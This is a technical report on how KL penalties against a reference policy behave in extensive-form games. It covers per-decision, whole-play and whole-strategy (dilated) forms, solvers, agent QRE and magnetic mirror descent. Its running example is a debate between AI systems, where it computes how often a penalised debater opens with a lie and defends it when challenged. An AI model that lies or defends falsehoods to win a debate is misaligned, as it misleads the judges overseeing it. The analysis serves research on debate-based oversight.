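# Per-decision and whole-sequence KL penalties in game trees and long debates

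## Game trees, reference policies and three ways to charge a KL penalty

A KL penalty reduces a player's reward during training when it behaves differently from a fixed reference policy. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Researchers add the penalty when they train game-playing programs and language models, so that the player pursues reward without drifting too far from behaviour they already trust, such as human play or honest answers. There is only one sensible way to apply the penalty to a player who makes a single decision, but when a player moves many times, researchers can apply it at each decision separately, along the play that occurs, or to the strategy as a whole. These three rules lead to different play, especially at decisions that rarely come up. Long debates between AI systems contain many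 such decisions, and a lie told at one of them may still win the debate.

### Debate as a game before a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for a human to judge directly. Two agents see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and then a human judge decides who won. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. The proposal depends on the empirical claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If the claim holds, Irving and colleagues hope that both debaters try to tell the truth in every Nash equilibrium, meaning every pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

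Later papers made this hope more precise. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), a verifier reads the messages and computes a payoff V for one debater and −V for the other. The rules succeed if, in every equilibrium, the debater who answers is right on almost all questions. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) goes further, with rules that make honesty a dominant strategy for both sides, so that it does best whatever the opponent does. This result covers problems that can be split into subclaims and whose answer doesn't depend on small errors in a few of them.

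These results concern what the payoffs reward. A KL penalty for departing from an honest reference policy is a different sort of safeguard, useful when the judge makes mistakes and the payoffs sometimes favour a lie.

Debates in actual training are short. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a single Gemini model to play both roles on mathematics problems. "Alice" writes a solution, "Bob" writes a critique, and in one variant Alice then writes a rebuttal. The judge, a weaker frozen model, votes several times on whether Alice is right. Alice's reward is r, the share of votes in her favor, and Bob's is 1 − r. The rewards sum to one rather than zero, but this doesn't change the equilibria. Both roles also reason before they write, and neither the opponent nor the judge sees that reasoning.

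### Trees, information sets and plans

Game theorists draw a game like this as a tree. Each node stands for everything that has happened so far and belongs to one of the players or to chance, which in a debate picks the question. Each branch is a move, and each leaf carries the payoffs. *AI safety via debate* gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, Bob proposes Bali, Alice objects that the passport will not arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. At every step the speaker could have said something else. The full case for an answer is the tree of all these arguments and counterarguments, but the judge sees only one path through it.

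The player to move often does not know exactly which node the game has reached. Bob reads Alice's solution but not her private reasoning, so if the visible text is the same, he cannot tell whether she noticed an error and hid it or noticed nothing. Nodes that the acting player cannot tell apart form an information set, and the player has to follow the same rule at all of them. A "decision" below means an information set. The theory also assumes perfect recall, meaning that players never forget what they have seen or done.

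A behavioural strategy gives the probability π(a|I) of each move a at each information set I. A complete plan instead fixes a move in advance for every situation that might come up, and a player can randomise by drawing one plan from a mixture before the game starts. A player with d decisions and A options at each has A^d plans (Kroer, 2022, *Lecture Note 6*), so ten decisions with ten options each make ten billion plans. Many of these differ only in instructions that would never be used, such as how to defend a lie in a plan that opens honestly. *On the Optimality of Dilated Entropy and Lower Bounds for Online Learning* (Fan, Kroer and Farina, 2024) therefore works with reduced plans, which skip any decision that the plan's own earlier moves rule out. From here on, "complete plan" means a reduced plan. With perfect recall, mixtures of plans and behavioural strategies can produce exactly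 the same play, so the choice between them is only a matter of description unless a penalty applies to the description itself.

The part of the tree below a node is a subgame if the players know when they have reached that node. Kroer uses the Cuban Missile Crisis to show why subgames matter. The United States either does nothing, for payoffs of 0 to itself and 2 to the Soviet Union, or responds. If it responds, the Soviet Union can compromise (2 and 1) or start a nuclear war (−1000 each). "Do nothing" paired with "nuclear war" is a Nash equilibrium, because the threat of war makes doing nothing the best American choice, and the Soviets lose nothing by making a threat they never have to carry out. But nobody would expect them to carry it out. A subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such threats by requiring a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. A decision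 that play never reaches has no effect on ordinary expected payoff, and one that play rarely reaches has very little.

Hidden information makes subgames harder to solve separately. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) illustrates this with a variant of Matching Pennies in which two players each choose heads or tails, player 1 wins by matching, and a match on tails pays double. Player 2 chooses first, in secret. Player 1 should then choose heads if the probability that player 2 chose heads is above two thirds, and tails if it is below. That probability depends on player 2's strategy higher up in the tree, so the rest of the game cannot be solved on its own without first assuming a belief about player 2's choice.

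### Reach probability and two kinds of value

The reach probability of a node is the chance that play arrives there. It is the product of the probabilities of all the moves on the way, so it splits into a factor for each player and a factor for chance. For a player's information set I, x(I) denotes the player's own factor, and c(I) denotes the product of the opponent's and chance's factors, summed over the nodes in I. Under perfect recall, the player's own factor is the same at every node in I, so the probability of reaching I is x(I)·c(I).

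Suppose a debater makes a certain false claim in one debate out of ten, and the opponent challenges it one time in five. For the debater's decision about how to answer the challenge, the own part of the reach is 0.1, the opponent's part is 0.2, and the full reach is their product, 0.02.

The action value Q(I,a) is the expected payoff after move a, given that play has reached I and everybody follows their strategies afterwards. The counterfactual value is c(I)·Q(I,a). It measures what the decision contributes if the player does everything possible to reach I while the opponent and chance behave as usual. In the example, if defending the claim earns 5 more than retracting it, the action values differ by 5 and the counterfactual values by 1. Kubicek and colleagues divide c(I) back out of their "counterfactual utility", but *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with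 Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) keeps it in, as this report does.

Simulating games from a decision onwards and averaging the results gives action values directly. Estimating counterfactual values from simulated games usually means dividing by small probabilities, which can make the estimates vary widely. Liu and colleagues give this as a reason why ordinary reinforcement learning avoids counterfactual values.

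### The penalty at a single decision

Let ρ be the reference policy and π the policy of the trained player. At one decision the KL divergence of π from ρ is

KL(π‖ρ) = Σₐ π(a)·log(π(a)/ρ(a)).

The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies agree. If an honest reference lies one time in a hundred, a player who never lies is 0.01 nats away from it, a player who lies half the time is 1.6 nats away, and a player who always lies is 4.6 nats away. If the reference gave lying zero probability, the divergence would be infinite for any player who sometimes lies, so the references considered here give every move a positive probability.

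The penalty strength α says how much payoff one nat costs (language-model papers usually write β). At a single decision the player maximises

J(π) = Σₐ π(a)Q(a) − α·KL(π‖ρ).

The solution takes a few lines. Define

π\*(a) = ρ(a)·exp(Q(a)/α)/Z, where Z = Σₐ ρ(a)·exp(Q(a)/α).

Taking logarithms gives Q(a) = α·log Z + α·log(π\*(a)/ρ(a)). Put this into J and the terms in ρ cancel, leaving

J(π) = α·log Z − α·KL(π‖π\*).

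The player cannot change the first term, and the second reaches its best value, zero, exactly when π = π\*. So the solution is π(a) ∝ ρ(a)·exp(Q(a)/α), and the best attainable value is α·log Z. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives the formula in much the same way, using only the fact that KL is never negative, and remarks that work on language models largely rediscovered a result already known in control theory and other fields.

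Under this formula, the player's odds of lying rather than being honest equal the reference's odds multiplied by exp(gap/α), where the gap is the extra payoff from lying. If the reference lies one time in a hundred and lying pays 3α more than honesty, the player lies about 17% of the time. The player lies half the time when lying pays about 4.6α more. The player's policy approaches the reference as α grows, and approaches always taking the best-paying move as α shrinks towards zero. For any α in between, the player lies more often than the reference when lying pays more than honesty, and less often, but still sometimes, when it pays less.

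### From one decision to many

Over a whole game, one can add up the local divergences and give each a weight:

penalty = α·Σ w(I)·KL(π(·|I)‖ρ(·|I)), with the sum running over the player's information sets.

Two choices of w turn this sum into a KL divergence in its own right.

Take w(I) = x(I)·c(I), the full reach, first. Compare the probability of some complete play of the game when the player follows π with its probability when the player follows ρ, leaving the opponent unchanged. The factors for the opponent and for chance are the same in both, so they cancel in the ratio. The logarithm of the ratio is then a sum of terms log(π(a|I)/ρ(a|I)), one for each decision the player made along the way. Averaged over plays, each decision contributes its local KL as often as play arrives there:

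KL between plays = Σ x(I)·c(I)·KL(π(·|I)‖ρ(·|I)).

This is the whole-play penalty. It is equivalent to adding up a KL penalty for each decision the player actually reaches and subtracting the total from the payoff. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) states that, in reinforcement learning without discounting, penalising KL at each state is the same as penalising it over full trajectories. Liu and colleagues call this kind of weighting "bidilated". They adopted it because a program that samples complete plays visits each decision with the right frequency and needs no correction.

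With w(I) = x(I), the player's own part alone, the sum is a divergence between mixtures of complete plans. Imagine that the player draws a plan from the top down, picking a move at each decision that the plan has not yet ruled out. The probability that I belongs to the plan is x(I). What the opponent will do has no bearing on this, since a plan has to cover every reply the opponent might make. The logarithm of the plan's probability under π over its probability under ρ is again a sum of local terms, this time over all decisions in the plan, so

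KL between mixtures of plans = Σ x(I)·KL(π(·|I)‖ρ(·|I)).

This is the whole-strategy penalty, called the dilated KL divergence in the game-solving literature. *Efficient Phi-Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games via Online Mirror Descent* (2022) gives the same sum. *A Sequence-Form Path-Following Method for Selecting Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria* (2026) uses the identity in the other direction, rewriting a relative entropy between mixed strategies as a dilated one.

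The per-decision penalty has no w. Each information set has its own optimisation problem, with the solution π(a|I) ∝ ρ(a|I)·exp(Q(I,a)/α), where Q includes only ordinary payoffs. The strategy has to solve all these problems at once, because the moves at one decision affect the values at others. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, describe such a policy as soft-optimal in the behavioural sense. With a uniform reference, the corresponding equilibrium is the agent quantal response equilibrium.

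The per-decision rule weighs the full action value against the local KL at every decision, even one that comes up once in a million games. This differs from using the sum with w(I) = 1 everywhere. In that sum, the KL at a decision counts in full, but the payoffs at stake there count only in proportion to the decision's reach, so the player would stay close to the reference at decisions that play rarely reaches.

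At a single decision under the whole-play penalty, x(I)·c(I) multiplies both the payoffs and the KL, so it drops out. Under the whole-strategy penalty, only x(I) drops out, and c(I) still multiplies the payoffs.

| Penalty | Weight w(I) | What the player sets against α times the local KL |
|---|---|---|
| Per-decision | none (separate problems) | action value |
| Whole-play | x(I)·c(I) | action value, less KL charges still to come |
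| Whole-strategy | x(I) | counterfactual value, less KL charges still to come |

If the opponent's choices let play reach I only one time in a hundred, the whole-strategy rule divides the stakes there by 100 but leaves the penalty per nat unchanged. At a player's last decision there are no later penalties to account for, so the per-decision and whole-play rules weigh the same action value against the same KL divergence.

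"Whole-sequence penalty" could mean either of the two weighted rules. In work on language models, a sequence is the text that the model produced. When *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) contrasts sequence-level with token-level KL, the sequence-level version attributes to each token the divergence of all the tokens after it, which makes it a whole-play penalty. In game solving, the sequences in "sequence form" are series of moves by one player, and Kroer warns students that they are not paths through the game tree. A penalty on them is a whole-strategy penalty. The ambiguity is harmless when a model writes a single answer to a given prompt. Nobody else moves between its tokens, so c(I) is 1 throughout and both rules reduce to the divergence between distributions over answers. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) gives the matching identity, that the expected sum of token divergences equals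 the divergence of the sequence. The two rules differ once an opponent speaks between a debater's turns.

The per-decision and whole-play rules are also easy to confuse. Kubicek and colleagues give a formula with KL terms inside the rewards and, directly below it, an objective that weighs an action value against KL at each information set. Whether the two describe the same rule depends on whether the action value includes the KL penalties from later decisions.

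### The small debate

A two-decision example is enough to distinguish the three penalties, and later sections solve it under each one. Debater A first chooses an honest or false opening. An honest opening ends the game with payoff 0. Debater B challenges a false opening with fixed probability 0.5, and an unchallenged false opening gives A a payoff of 1. If challenged, A either retracts, with payoff −1, or defends the falsehood, with payoff 4. A successful defence has a higher payoff than an unchallenged lie because the judge has seen a challenge fail. Under the reference policy, A opens falsely with probability 0.01 and, if challenged, defends with probability 0.01. The penalty strength is α = 1.

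B makes no strategic choices here. That is a simplification, and it means that any difference in A's behaviour comes from the penalty alone. A has three complete plans:

| Plan | Expected payoff | Probability under the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Open honestly | 0 | 0.99 |
| Open falsely, retract if challenged | 0 | 0.0099 |
| Open falsely, defend if challenged | 2.5 | 0.0001 |

A debater that lies and retracts when challenged scores zero on average, because the 1 from an unchallenged lie and the −1 from a retraction balance. A false opening therefore has a positive average score only if the debater sometimes defends the lie when challenged, which the reference policy does in only one debate out of 20,000.

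Write p for the probability that A opens falsely and d for the probability that A defends when challenged. The expected payoff is 2.5pd. Write k(y) for the KL divergence at a decision where A picks the dishonest move with probability y and the reference picks it with probability 0.01. The decision about the defence has own reach p and full reach p/2, so the objectives are:

- Whole-play: maximise 2.5pd − k(p) − ½p·k(d).
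- Whole-strategy: maximise 2.5pd − k(p) − p·k(d).
- Per-decision: choose d to maximise 5d − 1 − k(d), and choose p to maximise 2.5pd − k(p) with d held fixed.

Under the per-decision rule, A incurs the penalty k(d) for the defence only when it reaches that point, and k(d) does not affect its choice of opening.

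## Penalizing whole strategies: dilated entropy in sequence-form solvers

Even small games have too many complete plans to list, so a penalty on mixtures of plans is impractical to compute plan by plan. In one-card poker, each player receives a single card, puts in 10, and may then bet another 10 or fold. Ling, Fang and Kolter (2018), in *What Game Are We Playing?*, count 2^26 plans per player, or about 67 million, because each player has two yes-or-no decisions for each of 13 cards. Programs that solve such games describe strategies in the sequence form, which is more compact and also lets them compute the whole-strategy penalty with little computation.

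### The sequence form

The sequence form assigns each sequence of a player's own moves the product of those moves' probabilities. The entry for move a at decision I is therefore x(Ia) = x(I)·π(a|I), where x(I) is the entry for the sequence leading to I. The empty sequence has the entry 1, and the entries for the moves at I must add up to x(I).

In the small debate, A's entries are 1 − p for opening honestly, p for opening falsely, p(1 − d) for opening falsely and retracting, and pd for opening falsely and defending. A's expected payoff is

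0.5·p − 0.5·p(1 − d) + 2·pd.

Each coefficient is a payoff at the end of the debate times the probability that B makes the choice leading there. The expression simplifies to the 2.5pd of the previous section. It is linear in the entries but not in p and d. When both players have choices, the payoff is linear in each player's entries separately, and a linear program no larger than the game tree can find a Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game. In 13-card poker, 52 entries replace the 67 million plans.

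For very large games, even the linear program takes too much computation. Solvers instead improve the strategies in many small steps, as Farina, Kroer and Sandholm (2025) explain in *Better Regularization for Sequential Decision Spaces*. Each step needs a regularizer, which measures how far the new strategy is from the old one and keeps the step short. When the regularizer is a KL divergence, each step solves the same kind of problem that a penalised player does, but the reference is the latest strategy instead of a fixed one.

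### Dilated entropy and plans

The negative entropy of a single decision is Σₐ π(a)·log π(a). It is lowest when all moves are equally likely, so charging for it pushes a player towards random play. The dilated version for a whole game is

ψ(x) = Σ x(I)·Σₐ π(a|I)·log π(a|I) = Σ Σₐ x(Ia)·log(x(Ia)/x(I)),

with the outer sums running over the player's decisions. Dilation means taking a function made for one decision, applying it to the move probabilities there, and multiplying the result by the player's own reach x(I). Hoda, Gilpin, Peña and Sandholm introduced the construction in 2010. The multiplication keeps the function convex in the sequence-form entries, and it lets a solver handle one decision at a time, working from the end of the game back to the start.

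Ling and colleagues wanted to infer the unknown rules of a game, such as how someone has stacked a deck, from the way people play it. Nash equilibria are poorly suited to this because they give many moves probability zero and can change abruptly when a payoff changes slightly. A quantal response equilibrium changes smoothly, so they computed one by adding a dilated entropy penalty to each player's objective, with the same weight at every decision. Their Theorem 1 shows that the solution leads to the same play as the quantal response equilibrium of the reduced normal form, where each player picks a complete plan with probability proportional to the exponential of its expected payoff.

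The proof starts at the bottom of the tree. Suppose that after some move the player may face any of several last decisions, depending on what the opponent does. A plan specifies a reply to each, so a mixture of plans is a joint distribution over replies. Payoffs depend only on how often the player gives each reply at each decision, not on how replies at different decisions are correlated. Among all joint distributions with the same frequencies, the one that draws each reply independently has the most entropy, and its entropy is the sum of the entropies at the individual decisions. So maximising payoff plus entropy over whole sets of replies gives the same frequencies as maximising it separately at each decision.

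The second step joins this block to the tree above it. The decision where the player chose m contributes a term −x(m)·log x(m) to the entropy. The block below contributes +x(m)·log x(m), because the probabilities of its replies sum to x(m) rather than 1. The two terms cancel, leaving the entropy of a single, larger decision in which "m with this set of replies" counts as one move. Repeating the step up to the root merges all the player's decisions into one choice among reduced plans. The terms cancel only if both decisions have the same weight.

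Entropy by itself favours whichever opening leads to more plans. Two of the three plans in the small debate open falsely, so a debater that maximized entropy alone would open falsely two thirds of the time. Penalizing divergence from an honest reference strategy removes this bias. *A Sequence-Form Path-Following Method for Selecting Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria* extends the theorem to such references, and to games with any number of players and payoffs that need not sum to zero. Each plan's probability is then proportional to its probability under the reference times exp(payoff/α).

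The extension requires the reference to randomise separately at each decision. Suppose chance picks a question in physics or history, and the reference lies one time in a hundred on either. It could draw separately for each subject, or it could nearly always use one draw to settle both. An observer would see the same play either way, because only one subject comes up. But the mixtures of plans differ, and the divergence between plans splits into a sum of local divergences only when the reference draws separately. A policy given as ρ(a|I) meets this condition by construction.

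In random three-player games at most five moves long, with two options per move, the plan-based method took a median of 340 seconds, while the two sequence-form methods took about 8 seconds each. The plan-based method failed on all 20 instances of every larger size of that kind of game. The sequence-form methods solved many of those instances but also began to fail as the games grew.

### How strongly the penalty acts inside the tree

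Working backwards from the end of the game also shows what the penalty does at a single decision. Let g(I,a) collect what move a at decision I is worth: the payoffs from play that ends before the player moves again, each multiplied by the opponent's and chance's part of the reach, plus the values V of the player's possible next decisions. The player solves

V(I) = max over π of Σₐ π(a|I)·g(I,a) − α·KL(π(·|I)‖ρ(·|I)).

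The single-decision solution from the previous section applies, with g in place of Q. V(I) is the best attainable value, α·log Z. *The Power of Regularization in Solving Extensive-Form Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2022) sets up a local problem of this form for a general regularizer, and *Last-iterate Convergence in Extensive-Form Games* (Lee, Kroer and Luo, 2021) uses the same closed form for a solver's steps.

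Here x(I) has dropped out, while c(I) still multiplies the payoffs inside g but not the KL. Dividing the local problem by c(I) gives ordinary action values again and turns the price of a nat into

effective strength at I = α/c(I).

This applies to the local KL penalty and any later ones. From I onwards, the player acts as if that part of the game were the whole game and the penalty strength were α/c(I). If the opponent and chance rarely let play reach I, the penalty is strong, so the player stays close to the reference unless the stakes are very high. Multiplying the KL by c(I) as well, as the bidilated regularizer does, would remove this effect.

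A branch gets this protection only when the opponent or chance makes it rare. A debater who seldom lies gets no extra pull towards honesty at the decisions that come after a lie, because its own probability of lying is part of x(I), not c(I). That probability would affect its opponent, though. If B also had a penalty, c(I) at B's decision whether to challenge a false opening would be A's probability of lying. If A's penalty kept that probability at 1%, the effective strength of B's penalty would be 100α, and B would challenge about as often as its reference does, even if challenging had a much higher payoff.

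Making α small doesn't always fix this, as the Cuban Missile Crisis game shows. Suppose the reference chooses each option half the time and the United States responds with some tiny probability c. The penalty on the Soviet decision then has effective strength α/c, which keeps that decision near half compromise, half war. Responding therefore gives the United States an average payoff of −499, so it responds with probability of roughly exp(−499/α). This probability shrinks much faster than α, so α/c grows without limit as α goes to zero. As a result, one family of penalised equilibria converges to the Nash equilibrium that rests on the threat of war, while another converges to the credible one.

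Solvers designed to handle such branches keep c(I) from vanishing. The 2022 paper by Liu and colleagues also covers games where every move must have at least a small probability at every decision, a standard way to approximate equilibria that stay sensible after mistakes. *A Sequence-Form Path-Following Method for Selecting Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria* instead mixes a little random play into the opponents' strategies. Its penalty strength falls exponentially while the amount of random play falls only in proportion to a step parameter, so the effective strength also goes to zero.

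### The small debate under the whole-strategy penalty

With α = 1, the solution for debater A takes one multiplication per plan.

| Plan | Reference probability × exp(payoff) | Probability after normalising |
|---|---|---|
| Open honestly | 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 | 98.89% |
| Open falsely, retract if challenged | 0.0099 × 1 = 0.0099 | 0.99% |
| Open falsely, defend if challenged | 0.0001 × 12.18 = 0.00122 | 0.12% |

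A opens falsely 1.1% of the time, barely more than the reference's 1%. If B challenges, A defends the falsehood 11% of the time, eleven times as often as the reference. The formula for effective strength gives the same result. B challenges half of all false openings, so c(I) = 0.5 and the effective strength is 2. A's payoff is 5 higher for defending than for retracting, so the reference's odds of 1 to 99 are multiplied by exp(5/2). This gives odds of about 0.12, or a probability of 11%.

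Now suppose that the debate starts at the challenge, with the same payoffs, reference and α. No moves come before A's decision, so c(I) = 1, the odds are exp(5)/99, and A defends 60% of the time. The whole-strategy rule is therefore not subgame-consistent, meaning that solving a branch separately gives different play from solving the whole game and looking at that branch. The difference arises because the rule penalizes plans. A plan that includes "defend if challenged" is just as unusual, and adds just as many nats to the penalty, whether or not B issues the challenge. In half of the debates that open falsely, A incurs the penalty for this instruction without ever using it.

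The gap widens as the challenge becomes rarer. If B challenged only one false opening in a hundred, A would defend 1.05% of the time in the full game but still 60% of the time if the branch were solved separately. A would also open falsely more often, about 2.6% of the time, because an unchallenged lie earns 1. A program that re-solves the later stages of a game separately would need a penalty strength of α/c(I) to reproduce the full solution.

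### Why solvers use unequal weights

The unit weights in Ling and colleagues' theorem make the penalty easy to interpret, but for years solvers used other weights for speed. The error guarantees for small-step methods depend on the regularizer's strong convexity and its diameter. Strong convexity is a minimum upward curvature in every direction, which keeps the steps stable. The diameter is the greatest distance from the regularizer's central strategy to any other. Farina and colleagues quote guarantees for two such methods in which the error after T steps falls in proportion to 1/T and grows with the diameter, when the regularizer is scaled to curvature 1.

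Changing a probability at an early decision also changes the sequence-form entries below it, so the proofs used larger weights for early decisions. Hoda and co-authors showed that dilated functions are strongly convex but didn't say how strongly. In 2020, Kroer, Waugh and colleagues gave explicit weights for dilated entropy. A decision with nothing after it gets weight 2. Any other decision gets 2 plus twice the total weight of the decisions that may come next, calculated for the move that makes this total largest. Farina and colleagues replaced each 2 in this rule with a 1, which removed the doubling. For a player with ten decisions in a row, each offering a choice to stop or continue, the first decision's weight falls from 2,046 to 10, and the bound on the diameter falls by a factor of 4,096. They proved that the smaller weights suffice by showing that, on valid strategies, the weighted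 dilated entropy equals an ordinary entropy of the sequence-form entries with its own weights. The curvature of this ordinary entropy is much easier to calculate.

In 2024 Fan and colleagues returned to weights of 1. Earlier proofs had measured distance by summing the changes over all entries. Fan and colleagues instead used a norm that follows the shape of the tree. With this norm, the ratio of diameter to curvature for unit weights is at most the logarithm of the number of reduced plans, which is about 18 for 67 million plans. They also proved a limit on how well any learning method can do against an adversary in such trees, which implies that no other regularizer can improve on unit weights by more than logarithmic factors. So the weights that make the penalty a true KL between mixtures of plans are also close to the best for speed, at least when the solver sees the full payoff consequences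 of each strategy.

The choice of weights changes the final strategy if the penalty is kept at a fixed strength. Unequal weights break the cancellation in Ling and colleagues' proof, so the solution is no longer a quantal response over plans. At α = 1, A's opening barely changes under any weighting, so the following table gives solutions to the small debate at α = 0.25, with each weight multiplying the KL at its decision.

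| Weights from | Opening | Defence | False openings | False defences if challenged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | 1 | 1 | 69% | 99.6% |
| Farina and colleagues | 2 | 1 | 13% | 99.6% |
| Kroer, Waugh and colleagues | 6 | 2 | 1.3% | 60% |

The heavier weights at the opening make A look far more honest, but only because they penalize each nat of divergence there more. Anyone who uses a game solver's regularizer as a lasting penalty also inherits its weights, which the solver's designers chose to prove convergence, not to reflect which departures from the reference matter most.

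The weights don't have this effect when the solver eventually removes the penalty. Liu and colleagues (2022) first hold the penalty strength fixed, and their method converges exponentially fast to the unique penalised equilibrium of a zero-sum game. They then halve the strength in stages, and the distance to the set of Nash equilibria of the original game shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t after t steps. In the small debate, any of the three weightings would lead to a debater who always opens falsely and defends, since that plan has a payoff of 2.5 and the others have a payoff of 0.

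The same is true of a regularizer that only limits the size of each step. Lee and colleagues measure each step from a recent strategy, so the reference moves with the player and doesn't keep the strategy near a fixed point. They proved that if a game has only one Nash equilibrium, the strategies approach it exponentially fast with dilated entropy. In a game with several equilibria, the weights can still influence which one a solver finds.

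### Undilated and Euclidean regularizers

Lee and colleagues compared dilated entropy with the dilated squared Euclidean distance and with undilated versions of both, which treat the sequence-form entries as a plain list of numbers. Only dilated entropy gives each step in closed form. The dilated Euclidean version needs a small projection at every decision. The undilated Euclidean version needs a projection onto the whole set of strategies, which Farina and colleagues note can take time quadratic in the number of sequences when the tree is deep. Undilated entropy was so slow that Lee and colleagues ran it only on Kuhn poker, the smallest of their three test games. On Kuhn poker and a pursuit game, all the methods they ran did much better than CFR+, a standard poker-solving algorithm, but CFR+ did best on the larger Leduc poker.

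As lasting penalties, these functions would also differ in which parts of the tree they affect most. With undilated entropy, the divergence from a reference equals the whole-strategy penalty plus a term x(I)·log(x(I)/x_ρ(I)) for every decision I, apart from a linear correction. Here x_ρ(I) is the reference's own contribution to the probability of reaching I. A player who departs from the reference early is therefore penalized for the same departure again at each later decision on that branch.

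Euclidean distance hardly depends on how rare a move was under the reference. If the reference lies one time in a hundred, the KL penalty for switching to always lying is 4.6 nats, and half the squared Euclidean distance is 0.98. If the reference lies one time in a million, the KL penalty rises to 13.8 nats, while half the squared Euclidean distance rises only to 1.00.

The undilated Euclidean penalty is also weak at decisions that the player itself rarely reaches. If the player and the reference reach a decision equally often, the penalty for departing from the reference there is proportional to x(I)², while the payoff from departing is proportional to x(I), so the penalty becomes negligible relative to the payoff as x(I) gets small. In the small debate, a Euclidean strength of 100 keeps false openings to 1.5%, close to the reference, but A then defends the falsehood every time B challenges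 it.

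## Penalizing each decision by itself: agent quantal response and magnetic mirror descent

Under the whole-strategy penalty, how closely a debater keeps to its reference at a late decision depends on how often the opponent lets play get there. An older economic model, from *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1998), has no such dependence. It was meant to explain the mistakes people make in games with several moves, and it treats each of a player's decisions as the job of a separate, slightly noisy agent. A player's agents all care about that player's payoff, but each chooses only its own move and takes the others' behaviour as given. The equilibrium among these agents is called the agent quantal response equilibrium (agent QRE), and the per-decision penalty with a uniform reference leads to exactly this equilibrium.

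### One noisy agent per decision

In the usual version of agent quantal response, an agent at decision I picks move a with probability proportional to exp(λ·Q(I,a)). Q is the ordinary action value, and λ measures how precisely the agent responds to payoffs, so λ is 1/α in this report's notation. Economists usually read the formula as a model of error, in which the agent misjudges each payoff by a random amount and takes the move that looks best. Mistakes that lose little payoff are then more common than mistakes that lose a lot. A KL penalty with a uniform reference gives the same probabilities without assuming that the agent misjudges anything, and a non-uniform reference multiplies each exponential weight by ρ(a|I) before normalization.

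When players can see all earlier moves, one can solve the game backwards. The last player responds to known payoffs, the resulting probabilities give the action values one move earlier, and so on back to the first move (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018, *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*). With hidden information, an agent also needs a belief about which node of its information set the game has reached. Because every move has positive probability, play reaches every information set with positive probability, and Bayes' rule gives the belief.

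As λ grows, the limits of these equilibria are sequential equilibria, which rule out empty threats even in games with hidden information. In the Cuban Missile Crisis game, the Soviet agent chooses between payoffs of −1000 and 1 with the penalty at its full strength α, however rarely the United States responds. Even at α = 100, it would start a war only about once in 22,000 times. As α falls to zero, play converges to the credible equilibrium. With the whole-strategy penalty, play can also approach the equilibrium that rests on the threat of war.

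### People playing the centipede game

McKelvey and Palfrey tested the model on data from their 1992 experiment with the centipede game. Two players take turns choosing "take" or "pass". If player 1 takes at the first move, player 1 gets 40 cents and player 2 gets 10. Each pass doubles both amounts and swaps them between the players, so player 2 can take 80 cents at the second move, player 1 can take $1.60 at the third and player 2 can take $3.20 at the fourth. If nobody takes, player 1 ends up with $6.40 and player 2 with $1.60. In every Nash equilibrium player 1 takes at the first move, but players in the experiment rarely did.

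McKelvey and Palfrey's (2015) erratum to their 1998 paper lists the observed rates of taking and the rates predicted by the agent QRE at its best-fitting precision, λ = 1.70 per dollar. The game is small enough to solve for the normal-form QRE as well, where the noise applies to complete plans. The last column gives the normal-form QRE's rates at the same λ.

| Move | Games that got there | Observed rate of taking | Agent QRE | Normal-form QRE |
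|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 281 | 7% | 25% | 6% |
| 2 | 261 | 38% | 32% | 10% |
| 3 | 161 | 64% | 68% | 41% |
| 4 | 57 | 75% | 94% | 82% |

The two versions differ most in the middle of the game because of how they treat the last move. Under the normal-form version, player 2 reaches that move only if player 1 has passed twice, which happens 55% of the time. The stakes there are multiplied by this probability, so player 2 passes 18% of the time instead of 6%. That pass is worth $6.40 to player 1, so player 1 passes more often at the third move, which makes passing more attractive to player 2 at the second. Counting plans also favours a pass at the start, since two of player 1's three plans begin with a pass.

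The comparison favours the agent version because λ was chosen to fit it. But the normal-form version fits worse even with its own best λ, about 0.4. Its log-likelihood is then about −438, compared with −425 for the agent version and −527 for players who toss a coin at every move.

The agent version has clear faults too. It predicts three times as many takes at the first move as were observed, and in a six-move version of the game it predicts 24% where the observed rate was 0.7%. The best-fitting λ also drops from 1.70 to 0.61 between the two games, although it should stay the same if it measures a stable trait of the players. Goeree and colleagues point out that doubling the payoffs has the same effect as doubling λ, so the model predicts far more precise play by the last move than was observed. They prefer a rule that depends on the ratios of payoffs.

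Altruism could explain some of the passing, since a pass makes the total larger. *An experimental study of constant-sum centipede games* removed that possibility by keeping the total fixed, and subjects still often failed to reach the Nash outcome. So there is decent evidence that people make payoff-sensitive mistakes at each move, and weaker evidence for this exact formula. For a program trained with a per-decision penalty, the formula follows from the objective and doesn't depend on this evidence.

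### The magnetic mirror descent update

Solving backwards is impractical in a game with hidden information and thousands of decisions. Sokota and colleagues introduced magnetic mirror descent, which gets to a penalized equilibrium by many small steps. When it runs on each decision separately, the update is

πₜ₊₁ = the policy π that maximises Σₐ π(a)·Qₜ(a) − α·KL(π‖ρ) − (1/η)·KL(π‖πₜ).

The first term is the expected payoff, using the action values under both players' current policies. The second is the penalty for distance from the reference, which Sokota and colleagues call the magnet. The third penalizes distance from the player's own current policy, and it keeps the step short because Qₜ will be out of date once everybody has moved. The step size η controls how short. The solution is

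πₜ₊₁(a) ∝ [πₜ(a)·ρ(a)^(αη)·exp(η·Qₜ(a))]^(1/(1+αη)).

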